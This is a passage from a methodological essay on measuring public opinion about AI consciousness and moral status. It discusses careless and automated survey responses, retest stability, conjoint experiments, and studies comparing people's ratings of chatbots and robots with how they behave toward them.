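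Excluding respondents also changes who appears to be in the sample. People who said they were Hispanic failed absurd items 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white people. Pew thinks many of those who failed had lied about their ethnicity, so removing them isn't necessarily a loss. But the researcher has to reweight the sample afterwards. In an experiment, the checks should come before the vignette, so that the vignette can't influence who fails.

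Preventing bad answers is sometimes better than removing them. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had used it. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced chatbot use but made the answers worse.

### Reporting a range

Since no check finds all the bad answers, researchers should publish how the result changes under different assumptions about them. If r is the reported share of yeses, the share among genuine respondents is

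t = (r − c × m) / (1 − c).

Suppose 12% of an opt-in sample say that a chatbot is conscious. The table uses rates of bad answers from 4%, the low end of Pew's 2020 figures, to 18%, the share of respondents who failed Mercer's absurd items.

| Share of bad answers | All of them are no | Half are yes | 80% are yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 13.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 18% | 14.6% | 3.7% | impossible |

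The column where all bad answers are "no" could describe programs trained to deny that AI is conscious. The last cell is impossible because the bad answers alone would have produced 14.4% "yes" answers, more than the survey found.

An absurd item can narrow the range. If 6% of the same sample say they have been to the space station, bad answers probably add about 6 points to the chatbot question too. The true share is then 6 / (1 − c), which is 6.4% if the bad respondents always say yes and 6.8% if they say yes half the time, so the researcher hardly needs to know which. This assumes that bad respondents say yes equally often to both questions. It also doesn't correct for programs, which answer no to the space station question but still answer the one about chatbots.

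The researcher could then report that 12% said yes, that the figure is probably nearer 7% after allowing for careless answers, and that anything from about 4% to 15% is possible. With 1,000 respondents, the usual margin of error would have been only 2 points either way.

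## Telling unsettled answers from real disagreement

Attentive, honest people can still give answers that they wouldn't repeat a week later. This matters most when a survey seems to show a divided public. Ladak and Caviola, for instance, interpret the mix of very low and very high ratings for advanced AI in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* as polarisation, and expect that public views could diverge sharply as AI becomes more human-like. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that experts and the public are already split. But the same ratings would appear if many people had no settled view and happened to choose ratings near one end or the other that day.

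Suppose 200 people rate an AI system, and half answer 10 out of 100 while the other half answer 90. A week later, the researcher asks the same people again and gets 100 low answers and 100 high ones, as before. Three very different populations could produce these totals:

| | Low both times | Low, then high | High, then low | High both times | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a firm view | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
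| Half have a firm view, half flip a coin | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0.5 |
| Everyone flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Either survey alone shows two equal camps in every row, even though the last population has no camps. In the middle row, only 50 of the 100 unsettled people changed sides, because the other 50 gave the same answer twice by chance. Counting the people who switch therefore understates how many are unsettled.

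*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* criticises most preference surveys in AI research for asking their questions only once, which leaves it unclear whether differing answers reflect real disagreement or unsettled views.

### Opinions that form during the survey

Political scientists faced this problem long before anyone polled the public about AI. In the 1960s, Philip Converse analysed surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides with no apparent pattern. Their 1960 answers resembled their 1956 answers about as closely as their 1958 ones, whereas gradual changes of mind should have made them closer to the 1958 ones. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on such questions and that the rest answered almost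 at random.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can cause the same instability in people who do have views. This could happen with questions about AI. Someone who takes "conscious" to mean "responsive" one week and "able to suffer" the next could give different answers while holding the same view. A researcher can check by giving a random half of the sample a more precise question. If that half repeats its answers more often than the other half when asked again, the vague wording caused some of the instability.

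In the early 1990s, John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations, often conflicting ones, and answer on the basis of whichever come to mind. Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues described the steps involved: understanding the question, retrieving relevant thoughts, combining them into a judgement and fitting it to the answer scale. For example, a hypothetical respondent, Nadia, might remember a chatbot that comforted her friend and rate the chatbot's capacity for feeling at 5 out of 7. A week later, she might remember the same chatbot failing to count the letters in a word and rate it at 2, even though she read the question carefully both times. The mixture of thoughts she draws on is stable, but neither answer alone represents it well.

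People will even form opinions about things that don't exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so when the question made it easy to say they had none. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments with real but obscure bills, and argued that people guess what a bill does from its name and then judge the bill they have imagined. Opinions formed on the spot can therefore follow a pattern, and if everyone guesses in the same way, the survey results may look like a firm public view.

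Many respondents may think about "digital minds" for the first time when a survey asks about them. A pollster could ask about an invented type of AI to see how readily people give a rating. The "no" answers would need careful interpretation, though, because someone who believes that no machine can feel already has a considered answer, even for an invented machine.

### What asking twice can measure

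Repeated answers make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement is stable. One can think of each answer as the sum of a stable part, which the person would bring to the question again, and a passing part, which is different next time. If the passing parts are unrelated between the two surveys, and vary equally in both, then

retest correlation = variance of the stable parts / variance of the answers.

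Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 24 and a retest correlation of 0.5. The variance is 24² = 576. Half of that, 288, comes from stable differences between people, which have a standard deviation of √288, or about 17. The other half comes from passing variation in people's answers, which also has a standard deviation of about 17. The two standard deviations don't sum to 24 because only the variances add.

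This affects anyone who wants to study "believers". If the average rating is 30, people who answered 78 will average only about 30 + 0.5 × (78 − 30) = 54 when asked again. A researcher who chooses interviewees based on one high rating will find many of them lukewarm, even though nothing has happened to change their minds.

Unstable answers also weaken correlations. Suppose a survey asks how conscious an AI system is and how much its welfare matters. The standard formula is

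observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other).

If people's belief that an AI system is conscious and their moral concern for it have a true correlation of 0.6, and the two ratings have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. The shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 36% to about 13%. A researcher might conclude that moral concern has little to do with whether people think the system is conscious, even though the two are closely connected in people's stable views.

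Researchers can estimate the correlation between people's stable views on consciousness and welfare by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two ratings' reliabilities. This correction assumes that temporary fluctuations in the two ratings are unrelated. But someone in a generous mood may rate both consciousness and welfare higher that day. This would raise the observed correlation, and the correction would then inflate it further. Asking about consciousness one week and welfare the next largely avoids the problem.

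The retest correlation can be too high if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. It can be too low if some people have read something persuasive in between and lastingly changed their minds. An interval of a week or two is a reasonable compromise. Re-asking 200 people is enough for a rough figure. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60.

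The stable part also isn't the same as the conceptual judgement, because it includes any surprise reaction that lasts, like Omar's.

### Moral dilemmas asked three times

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, describe stability over time as relatively neglected in research on moral judgement. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, tested it with invented scenarios. He asked people about the same six dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. In one, poison gas is about to kill five workers, and a visitor can divert it into a room with only one person. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should sacrifice one person to save the others. Rehren changed the characters' names each time to make the stories harder to recognise.

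The average retest correlation was 0.67 between the first two rounds and 0.74 between the last two. About half of the ratings changed between the first two rounds, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. The share that crossed varied widely by dilemma, with 20% in the gas story and 6% in a story about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for the organs.

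If these people had been persuaded of something, their new ratings should have lasted. Rehren could check this because he had three rounds of ratings. A one-point change in one interval went with a change of about 0.4 points in the opposite direction in the other. This figure would be about 0.5 if every change were a passing fluctuation of the same typical size, and near zero if every change lasted and later changes were unrelated to earlier ones, so the result is much closer to passing fluctuation. If reasons were driving the changes, one would also expect people who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking to be more likely to change their ratings, but they were not.

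Rehren found that answers to dilemmas were about as stable as answers to plain statements about right and wrong in existing data, though he had expected them to be less stable. Outlandish scenarios therefore don't necessarily get unstable answers. Even so, a retest correlation of 0.7 is probably an optimistic guess for questions about AI minds, because far fewer people have thought about whether software can feel than have firm views about killing. Rehren also analysed only the 241 of his 461 initial participants who came back twice and passed every attention check, and they may well be more consistent than the rest.

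### Weinberg and Knobe on unusual cases

Philosophers often test a theory by asking whether it matches people's judgements about invented cases. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that even a little noise can undermine this method. He imagines a device that distinguishes acids from bases and is right 95% of the time. It tests 15 samples and calls all of them acids. If every combination of acids and bases was equally likely beforehand, the probability that all 15 are acids is

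0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

The theory that fits every reading is far more probable than any single rival, but it is still more likely false than true. With only five samples, its probability would be about 77%.

A researcher who builds a theory to fit every result from 15 vignettes about AI may be fitting noise. For example, the results might suggest that people credit a system with feelings if it has a body or talks about itself, except when it works in a hospital. The hospital exception may reflect how people think, or it may come from one unreliable result. In *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, Weinberg recommends simpler theories when the data are noisier. His example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers abandoned because of a few counterexamples. He thinks it could still be true.

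How much this matters for surveys depends on the kind of error. Weinberg also describes a device that is right only 51% of the time but whose errors are independent, so its average reading becomes trustworthy after enough tests. The part of people's answers that changes from moment to moment behaves the same way and averages out across many respondents. The 95% device gives the same reading however often it tests the same sample, so repeating the test can't expose its mistakes. A misleading phrase in a vignette creates a similar problem, because it can mislead every respondent in the same way. Weinberg's argument is therefore a better reason to write more vignettes than to recruit more respondents.

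Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, presents evidence that looks like the opposite of Weinberg's. In one case he discusses, Mr. Truetemp has a device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. A 2008 study suggested that whether people say he *knows* the temperature depends on which story they have just read. The statistical evidence was borderline, and replications, including one with 1,626 people, found nearly identical answers whichever story came first. Knobe also reports a large cross-cultural study in which 47% of people said that free will is possible in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and the split didn't differ significantly between world regions.

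Disgust doesn't seem to sway moral judgement either. A review of 51 experiments, in which people sat in filthy rooms or listened to someone vomiting, corrected for unpublished results and found no effect on how harshly they judged others. Weinberg concedes that cultural differences he and two colleagues reported in judgements about knowledge failed to replicate. Knobe accepts that some effects are real, such as the influence of one trolley dilemma on judgements about the next, but regards them as exceptions.

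#### Why the average can hold still while people move

Knobe's evidence is about the pattern of answers in a group. He describes the Truetemp ratings as "all over the place", but they were spread the same way in each version of the experiment. He says his claim is compatible with one person having different intuitions about the same question on different occasions. Groups in different places can show the same pattern of answers even if no individual's answer is predictable.

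In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 24, if 1,000 people answer twice, the average will usually move by less than one point. But if the passing parts of their answers follow a bell curve, the typical individual's answer will move by about 19 points. A stable national average therefore can't show that each person has a settled view.

Knobe reports that 42% of people with the lowest scores on a test of reflective thinking said free will was impossible in the deterministic universe, compared with 63% of those with the highest. Random answers wouldn't correlate with a test score, so at least some of this disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. But people can also be conflicted themselves. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, posted on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen report that across fifteen thought experiments, people often felt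 drawn to the answer they didn't give, especially when it was a popular one. They base this on people's own reports and on how they moved their computer mouse as they chose. This is consistent with Zaller's view that people weigh conflicting considerations, although someone can feel torn and still reach the same conclusion every time.

Cultural differences over AI may turn out larger than those over Truetemp. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports that agreement with a statement that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness differed by up to 78 percentage points between cultures, with 93% to 100% agreeing in Arabic-speaking regions. This is the largest gap CIP found, so the typical difference is smaller, but indecision alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Knobe tentatively suggests that culture shapes people's judgements mainly on topics they openly discuss.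 If he is right, judgements about AI minds should diverge between cultures as the subject becomes a normal topic of conversation, even if judgements about obscure thought experiments don't.

### The same feature, opposite effects

People can also disagree in a stable way about what counts as a sign of consciousness. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, had 123 South Koreans read 99 passages written by the chatbot Claude 3 Opus and rate how conscious it seemed in each, from 1 to 5. Three of the researchers had scored every passage on eight features, such as emotion, knowledge, fluency and reflection on its own inner states, so the team could estimate how each feature affected each respondent's ratings.

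For 82 of the 123 people, the features predicted the ratings better than chance. Ratings tended to be higher for passages in which the chatbot reflected on itself or expressed emotions, and lower for those in which it displayed knowledge. The researchers sorted the 82 people into seven groups with similar patterns. Fluent language lowered the ratings in one group and raised them in another.

If fluency raises ratings by half a point for half the respondents and lowers them by half a point for the rest, its average effect is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would report that fluency makes no difference. The usual vignette experiment, in which each person reads one version, has the same problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups isn't enough to estimate how far wording changes moral judgements,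 and they ran a study in which the same people responded to different wordings.

In the study by Kang and colleagues, the features didn't significantly predict the ratings of the other 41 people. These people may have been undecided, but they may also have given nearly every passage the same rating or paid attention to something the researchers hadn't scored. Someone with the settled view that no chatbot is conscious, who rated all 99 passages 1, would be in this group.

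The seven groups also call for caution because they average only about 12 people each, and statistical methods for finding groups will usually find some even in random data. In a follow-up, *AI models as consciousness attributors*, Kang and Kim (2026) left out one respondent at a time and found that 79 of the 82 stayed in the same group. This shows that the groups don't depend on any one respondent, but it doesn't test whether a person who distrusted fluency would still distrust it a week later.

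A retest would settle that, but the researchers could also run an easier check on the existing data. They could estimate each person's response to fluency from 50 of the passages and again from the other 49. If the people who give more fluent passages lower ratings in one set also do so in the other, then fluency does have opposite effects on different people, at least during the survey.

Kang and Kim also had nine AI models each rate the passages 30 times. In 268 of the 270 runs, the ratings most closely matched the human group that gave the most weight to self-reflection. If models like these answer a survey, they could look like a large block of people with unusually firm views, so retesting does not guard against automated answers.

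### A chatbot argues for digital humans

In another experiment, researchers tested how easily people's views on digital minds change. They asked 400 Americans, recruited through Prolific, to imagine exact computer simulations of humans, with the same capacity for suffering. Participants rated how bad it would be to harm one of these digital humans, from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human), and answered the same question about a chimpanzee. Each then had a four-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A random half heard arguments that harming a digital human is as wrong as harming a biological one, and the others heard the equivalent case for chimpanzees.

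Among those who discussed digital humans, the average rating for harming one rose from 44.4 to 56.9, and the average rating of digital humans' capacity to suffer rose from 53.7 to 63.7. Before the conversation, the harm ratings had a standard deviation of 36. Ratings spread evenly across the scale would have had one of 29, so many were near the two ends. A poll taken at that point could have shown a polarised public, even though a few minutes of argument then moved the average considerably.

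For both digital humans and chimpanzees, the conversation closed between 22% and 23% of the gap between the starting average and 100. By that measure, views on digital humans were no easier to move. The rating for chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points, from 83.9 to 87.6, but this doesn't show that people have firmer views about animals, because the rating had much less room to rise.

The change also differs from the wavering that Rehren measured. At the end of the survey, participants saw their earlier answers and could leave them alone, which removes most accidental variation. Some may have heard a good argument and accepted it. Others may have wanted to please the researchers, since the survey invited them to revise their answers right after an AI had pressed them to. The researchers concede that this probably explains some or much of the effect, and they planned to ask the same people again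 about a month later.

A stronger design would add a second chatbot that argues *against* the moral worth of digital humans and randomly assign people to one of the two. If each chatbot shifts people toward its own position and the difference lasts a month, the arguments people happen to hear first have a lasting influence on their views. If both groups return to their original views, those views were more settled than they appeared right after the conversation.

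### Does deliberation reveal a view or create one?

If first answers change so easily, researchers could give people information and time to discuss the question, then treat what they say afterwards as their real opinion. This assumes that people already held that opinion and that deliberation uncovered it.

Reflection alone may not change much. Knobe describes a study that tried four ways of making people think harder about four philosophical cases: a forced delay, a financial incentive, a request to justify the answer and a task meant to make them think analytically. None of them affected the judgements. The conversations about digital humans did change judgements, but they supplied new arguments as well as time to think. Participants who said that the chatbot had raised points they hadn't considered also changed their harm ratings more. This fits the idea that deliberation adds to the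 considerations a person draws on, though people eager to please might both praise the chatbot and change their ratings.

Researchers can test whether the views people reach through deliberation depend on how it is run. They could randomly assign people to groups that get the same arguments in a different order, or from different moderators, and ask everyone again some weeks later. If the groups end up with similar views and individuals then keep them, it is reasonable to say that deliberation has brought out something people were already disposed to think. If the groups end up with different views, the process has created at least part of those views. Agreement within each group would be weak evidence either way, because group members influence one another.

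Views that people form by deliberating in a study may be more useful than first reactions for anticipating the politics of AI, because any real dispute over the rights of AI systems will expose people to months of argument. For this purpose, the arguments in the study have to resemble the ones people will actually hear, including those from companies and campaigners with a stake in the answer. Deliberation doesn't suit a poll of current opinion, because the participants no longer resemble a public that hasn't deliberated. It is better to publish the first answers with the retest correlation, so that readers can see how stable those answers are from one week to the next.

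## Measuring moral status and comparing ratings with behaviour

Even if a person's answers about an AI system's mind stay the same from week to week, they don't show how that person thinks the system should be treated. In an April 2025 YouGov survey, quoted in the forum post *considerations regarding being nice to ais*, 10% of Americans said that current AI systems are conscious, but 46% said that people should be polite to chatbots. At least 36% therefore favoured politeness without saying that AI systems are conscious.

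Some of the 36% may not grant chatbots moral status, since someone can favour politeness because rudeness is a bad habit or because children are listening. Questions about how wrong it would be to harm a machine have the same problem, since smashing a robot vacuum cleaner wrongs its owner. A question about moral status has to rule out such reasons. A researcher could ask, "Suppose the owner agrees, nobody else minds and a free replacement is available. Would it still be wrong to damage the machine?" If the average rating is much lower than for the ordinary question, much of the original rating reflected concern for people.

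People can also believe that a being suffers and still not protect it. Many meat-eaters agree that pigs feel pain, and a respondent could likewise think that a chatbot suffers but oppose any law to protect it.

Ladak and colleagues' study of 26 entities supports measuring morality separately from mental capacities. They asked participants two questions each about agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. A statistical model with these as four separate factors fitted the answers well, and better than models with one or two factors. The AI systems also ranked differently on mental and moral agency. Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AIs on mental agency but relatively low on moral agency. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest of the AIs on moral agency, level with a chimpanzee. However, one of the moral agency questions asked how wrong it would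 be for the entity to harm a person, so the car's score may partly reflect how easily a car can kill someone.

### Rights for sentient AI and rights for AI

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,585 registered voters, in which 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, and 12% were not sure. Because the two surveys asked different questions, these figures don't show that support fell between 2023 and 2026.

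The AIMS item stipulates that the AI is sentient, so someone who thinks no machine will ever feel anything can still agree that a sentient one would deserve rights. The 2026 question didn't mention sentience.

The answer options differ as well. AIMS respondents rated a statement on a six-point agreement scale with a separate "no opinion" option, while respondents to the 2026 poll had to choose between two packages. Neither package suits someone who wants both a law against tormenting AI systems and humans to stay in control of them. The word "personhood" may also put off people who would accept a few limited rights.

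The 2026 poll's restriction to registered voters probably matters less and is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Support in that poll was 21% among voters under 30 and 24% among Black voters, one of the highest figures for any group, and both figures are far below 38%.

The invented public below would produce both results without anyone changing their mind:

| People | View | AIMS item | 2026 poll |
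|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Sentient AI would deserve rights, and it will exist one day | agree | eligible for rights |
| 15 | Sentient AI would deserve rights, but it will never exist | agree | tool |
| 12 | Sentient AI would deserve some rights, but humans must control it | agree | tool |
| 50 | No machine should have rights, sentient or not | disagree | tool |
| 12 | Undecided | no opinion | not sure |

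Public opinion may still have changed between 2023 and 2026, but these two figures can't show it. To find out why the figures differ, a pollster could randomly assign each person one of four versions of the question: an agreement scale or a choice between two packages, each with and without the word "sentient". If leaving out that word lowered support from 38% to 28%, a study with about 350 people per wording would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

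Conditional questions can reveal which principles people hold, but they poorly predict what people will support in practice. Readers of the Emma stories rated her feelings below an ant's even after learning that all experts considered her conscious. Similarly, many of the 38% might never accept that a real system meets the condition.

### Agreement scales, trade-offs and conjoint experiments

Agreement scales show whether people accept a principle, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The level of agreement also depends heavily on which principle the researcher picks. In the same 2023 survey, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, almost twice as many as supported legal rights. A survey that asks about only one kind of protection can therefore make the public look generous or strict, depending on the protection chosen.

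Forced trade-offs measure which party respondents would put first, not how much they think each one matters. Suppose respondents can save either one person or one AI system from a fire. Someone who thinks the AI matters a tenth as much as a person will save the person, and so will someone who thinks it doesn't matter at all. A researcher can tell them apart by raising the number of AI systems to 20 or 100. This works only for respondents who are willing to add up harms, since some would save the person however many AI systems were at stake.

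In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles whose features vary at random. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 Americans to choose, 13 times each, which of two "artificial beings" it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each profile listed seven of eleven features. For example, one being might express emotions "to a great extent" and have no physical body, while the other expressed none and looked human.

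For each feature, the researchers estimated the average marginal component effect:

effect = share of beings chosen at one level − share chosen at the baseline level.

The other features vary at random, so their influence averages out. The table shows how much a feature's highest level raised the chance of being chosen, compared with its lowest.

| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
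| Acts on moral judgements | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
| Acts autonomously | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |

These figures don't measure how many people grant AI moral status. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, even if they thought none of these beings mattered, so the average is 50% whatever people think of AI. The three levels of each feature in the first row were equally common, so beings that didn't act on moral judgements at all must have been chosen about 38% of the time, and those that acted on them to a great extent about 62%.

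In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, a longer manuscript about the experiment, Ladak, Harris and Anthis compared the choices of participants who thought it could never be wrong to harm an artificial being with those of everyone else. They found a difference for only one feature, intelligence, and it became borderline after a correction for the number of tests. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to rank the features, but it also means that the choices barely distinguish people who think AI can have moral status from people who don't.

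Acting on moral judgements had twice the effect of trying to avoid damage, which is surprising if people care mainly about suffering. The researchers suggest that people find AI threatening and grant it consideration only if it seems well-intentioned. Alternatively, participants may have been judging how each being deserved to be treated. Many people would find it worse to hit a kind person than a cruel one, without thinking that the cruel person lacks moral status.

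Participants could also have taken "harm" to mean kicking a robot in one profile and deleting a program in another, which might explain part of the effect of having a body. When the researchers asked 20 new participants how they had understood the word, most said it covered both physical and psychological damage. Almost half said they had chosen beings that seemed more human. These answers make a simple misunderstanding less likely, but 20 people are too few to rule it out.

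### People who spare an AI they think cannot suffer

Hypothetical choices have no consequences for participants, so researchers have also offered people money to harm an AI. In *Moral Concern for AI*, Allen, Lewis and Caviola (2025) had 498 Americans play a three-round game with GPT-4o. In each round, participants could harm the AI for a small bonus. It vividly simulated suffering if they did and thanked them if they refrained.

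Participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, but on average they harmed the AI in only 1.4 of the 3 rounds, giving up the money slightly more than half the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, reports an average of 1.8 rounds among 394 participants, so the reluctance is more certain than the exact rate of refusal.

People's behaviour can differ from their sceptical ratings without revealing a hidden belief or making the ratings invalid. Someone might deny that a chatbot suffers because saying otherwise sounds silly, and then act on a belief they won't admit to, but the results can also be explained without this.

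The first alternative is caution. Suppose the bonus is 10 cents and a participant thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI can suffer, the public's median estimate in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Refusing the bonus makes sense if avoiding real suffering is worth more than $2 to them ($0.10 / 0.05). So someone who truthfully says they are sceptical could still refuse the bonus every time.

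Habit or self-image could also explain why people avoid harming the AI. People are used to stopping when someone begs them to, and may stop before considering who is begging. Others may not want to see themselves as someone who would cause screams for a little money. Some may find the AI's long descriptions of pain unpleasant to read. Willingness to harm the AI declined in later rounds, which could reflect either this discomfort or growing sympathy.

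Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the game:

| Change | If people now harm the AI more often |
|---|---|
| Hide the AI's replies | reading the replies was part of what put them off |
| Replace the AI with a program that prints fixed sentences, and tell participants so | they had thought the AI might have a mind |
| Let participants take the bonus without learning whether this harms the AI | they may have been protecting their self-image |

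The second change matters most for studies of AI minds. If people spare a program that prints fixed sentences as often as they spare GPT-4o, their restraint isn't evidence that they attribute a mind to GPT-4o. Researchers should also vary the bonus, because a refusal to harm an AI for 10 cents shows very little concern if most people would harm it for a dollar.

Noise can also make behaviour seem less connected to ratings than it is, because three rounds of a game give only a rough measure of how a person usually acts.

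### Ratings that depend on how people treat the machine

People's beliefs about whether something has a mind and the way it is treated can influence each other, although researchers usually assume that people first decide whether it has a mind and then how to treat it. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes four 2013 experiments by Ward and colleagues, in which people attributed more mind to a robot, a vegetative patient or a corpse after learning that someone had harmed it on purpose.

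Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot version with 429 people and then with 677. Participants read about a robot called George, who either could or couldn't detect and show emotions. A Dr. Richardson either re-oiled George's circuits regularly or regularly stabbed a scalpel into its sensors. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that George could experience pain:

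| | Stabbed | Re-oiled |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First experiment, no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second experiment, shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second experiment, no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The stabbing raised the average by about 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second, although it gave no new information about what George was capable of. Most people still disagreed that George could feel pain.

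Participants nevertheless condemned the stabbing. On a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"), the stabbing averaged 2.3 in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second, compared with about 5.1 for re-oiling. George's emotional abilities raised the pain ratings by 0.8 to 1 point but had no detectable effect on these moral ratings. People therefore seem to have had reasons for condemning Dr. Richardson that had little to do with George's pain.

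People may have thought it was wrong to stab the robot George because of what the act suggested about Dr. Richardson's character. Participants rated him as much less helpful and caring towards others when he harmed George. Damage to someone else's property may be a weaker explanation, because people still thought the stabbing was wrong in the second experiment, where Richardson had created George himself. In the first, he had attacked George out of envy of its creator. A question about whether an act is wrong can therefore measure what people think of the person who did it, so studies of moral status should include a separate question about the victim.

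#### Did the harm also make George seem less human?

The stabbing didn't detectably change the average of 18 other ratings of George's mind, such as whether it could feel fear or make plans. Wieringa and colleagues split this total effect into an indirect part, which runs through the pain rating, and a direct part:

- First experiment: 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05
- Second experiment: 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01

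They interpret the negative direct effect as a sign that people also dehumanised the robot, perhaps to justify the harm.

A simpler explanation is that the stabbing affected only the pain rating. People who rate pain highly also tend to give high ratings on the rest of the scale. If harm raises only the pain rating, the calculation has to produce a negative direct effect to bring the total back to zero. The danger is the same as in adjusting for surprise, because the researchers adjusted for an answer that the story itself had changed.

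There is better evidence that people play down a machine's mind when its treatment is uncomfortable to think about. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, told participants about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. A third of them also read that the robots work in radioactive mines, where they die early, and another third that the robots gradually wear out and die. In the final sample of 519, average ratings out of 100 were:

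| Description | Can comprehend harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from humans | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Also wears out and dies | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Also dies from work in radioactive mines | 40.1 | 35.3 |

Describing the robot miners as wearing out made no detectable difference, so the mere mention of death wasn't responsible for the effect. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people deny that the miners understand harm to avoid feeling bad about using them. Some participants may instead have reasonably inferred that nobody would build a robot for such work if it could understand what was happening to it.

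Moral concern fell by about 14 to 16 points, and in the researchers' analysis, lower ratings of comprehension account for only 4 to 5 of those points. These estimates are rough because participants gave both ratings on the same page. But they suggest that moral concern can fall substantially without a matching change in people's attributions of mind.

Mind ratings moved in opposite directions in the two studies, possibly because Dr. Richardson is a villain whom readers can condemn without giving anything up, while the mining robots do dangerous work that humans would otherwise have to do. To measure what people think of an AI's mind, researchers should ask about it before describing how anyone treats the AI.

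### Which measures should agree

No single rating or behaviour can serve as the standard for all the others, so researchers compare several measures. They look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between measures meant to capture the same thing, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement between measures meant to capture different things. In the AI Harm Game, people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy harmed the AI more. This is some convergent evidence that the game involves moral restraint, but selfish people may just care more about the bonus.

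*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a fuller set of comparisons between ratings and behaviour. In the study, 410 Americans rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100 and answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their choice. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it conflicted with their first answer, people switched in 58% of cases.

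At the end, participants rated their trust in ChatGPT's advice. The correlations were:

| | Trust on this task | Trust in general | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness rating | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Advice followed | 0.58 | 0.41 | |

The second row is convergent evidence about trust, since people who said they trusted the advice followed it more often. The correlation was stronger for trust on this task than for trust in general, as we would expect from a valid measure.

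The first row shows why stated trust can't replace behaviour. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but Colombatto and colleagues found strong evidence against a positive correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking. Both ratings are self-reports, so a generally warm attitude to ChatGPT, or a habit of choosing high numbers, could raise both. These influences are less likely to affect whether people follow its advice on population figures.

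This doesn't make the consciousness ratings invalid. Someone can think that ChatGPT has feelings without thinking that it knows whether Colombia has more people than Germany. A behaviour is a useful test of a rating only if the belief being rated ought to affect that behaviour. Whether people choose to harm or spare an AI is a much better test of their beliefs about its suffering than whether they take its advice.

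Ratings of other mental states did predict advice-taking. People who thought ChatGPT was more capable of reasoning, remembering and similar abilities followed its advice more, while those who attributed more happiness, fear and other feelings to it followed its advice slightly less. A single score for how much mind people attributed to ChatGPT would have combined these opposite relationships.

#### Do agency and experience stay separate for AI?

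That result supports treating the two dimensions of perceived mind separately. The way the ratings group together also supports this, though less clearly. Colombatto and colleagues asked about 20 mental states and found two components, which they call intelligence and experience. ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 on the intelligence states and 12 on the experience states.

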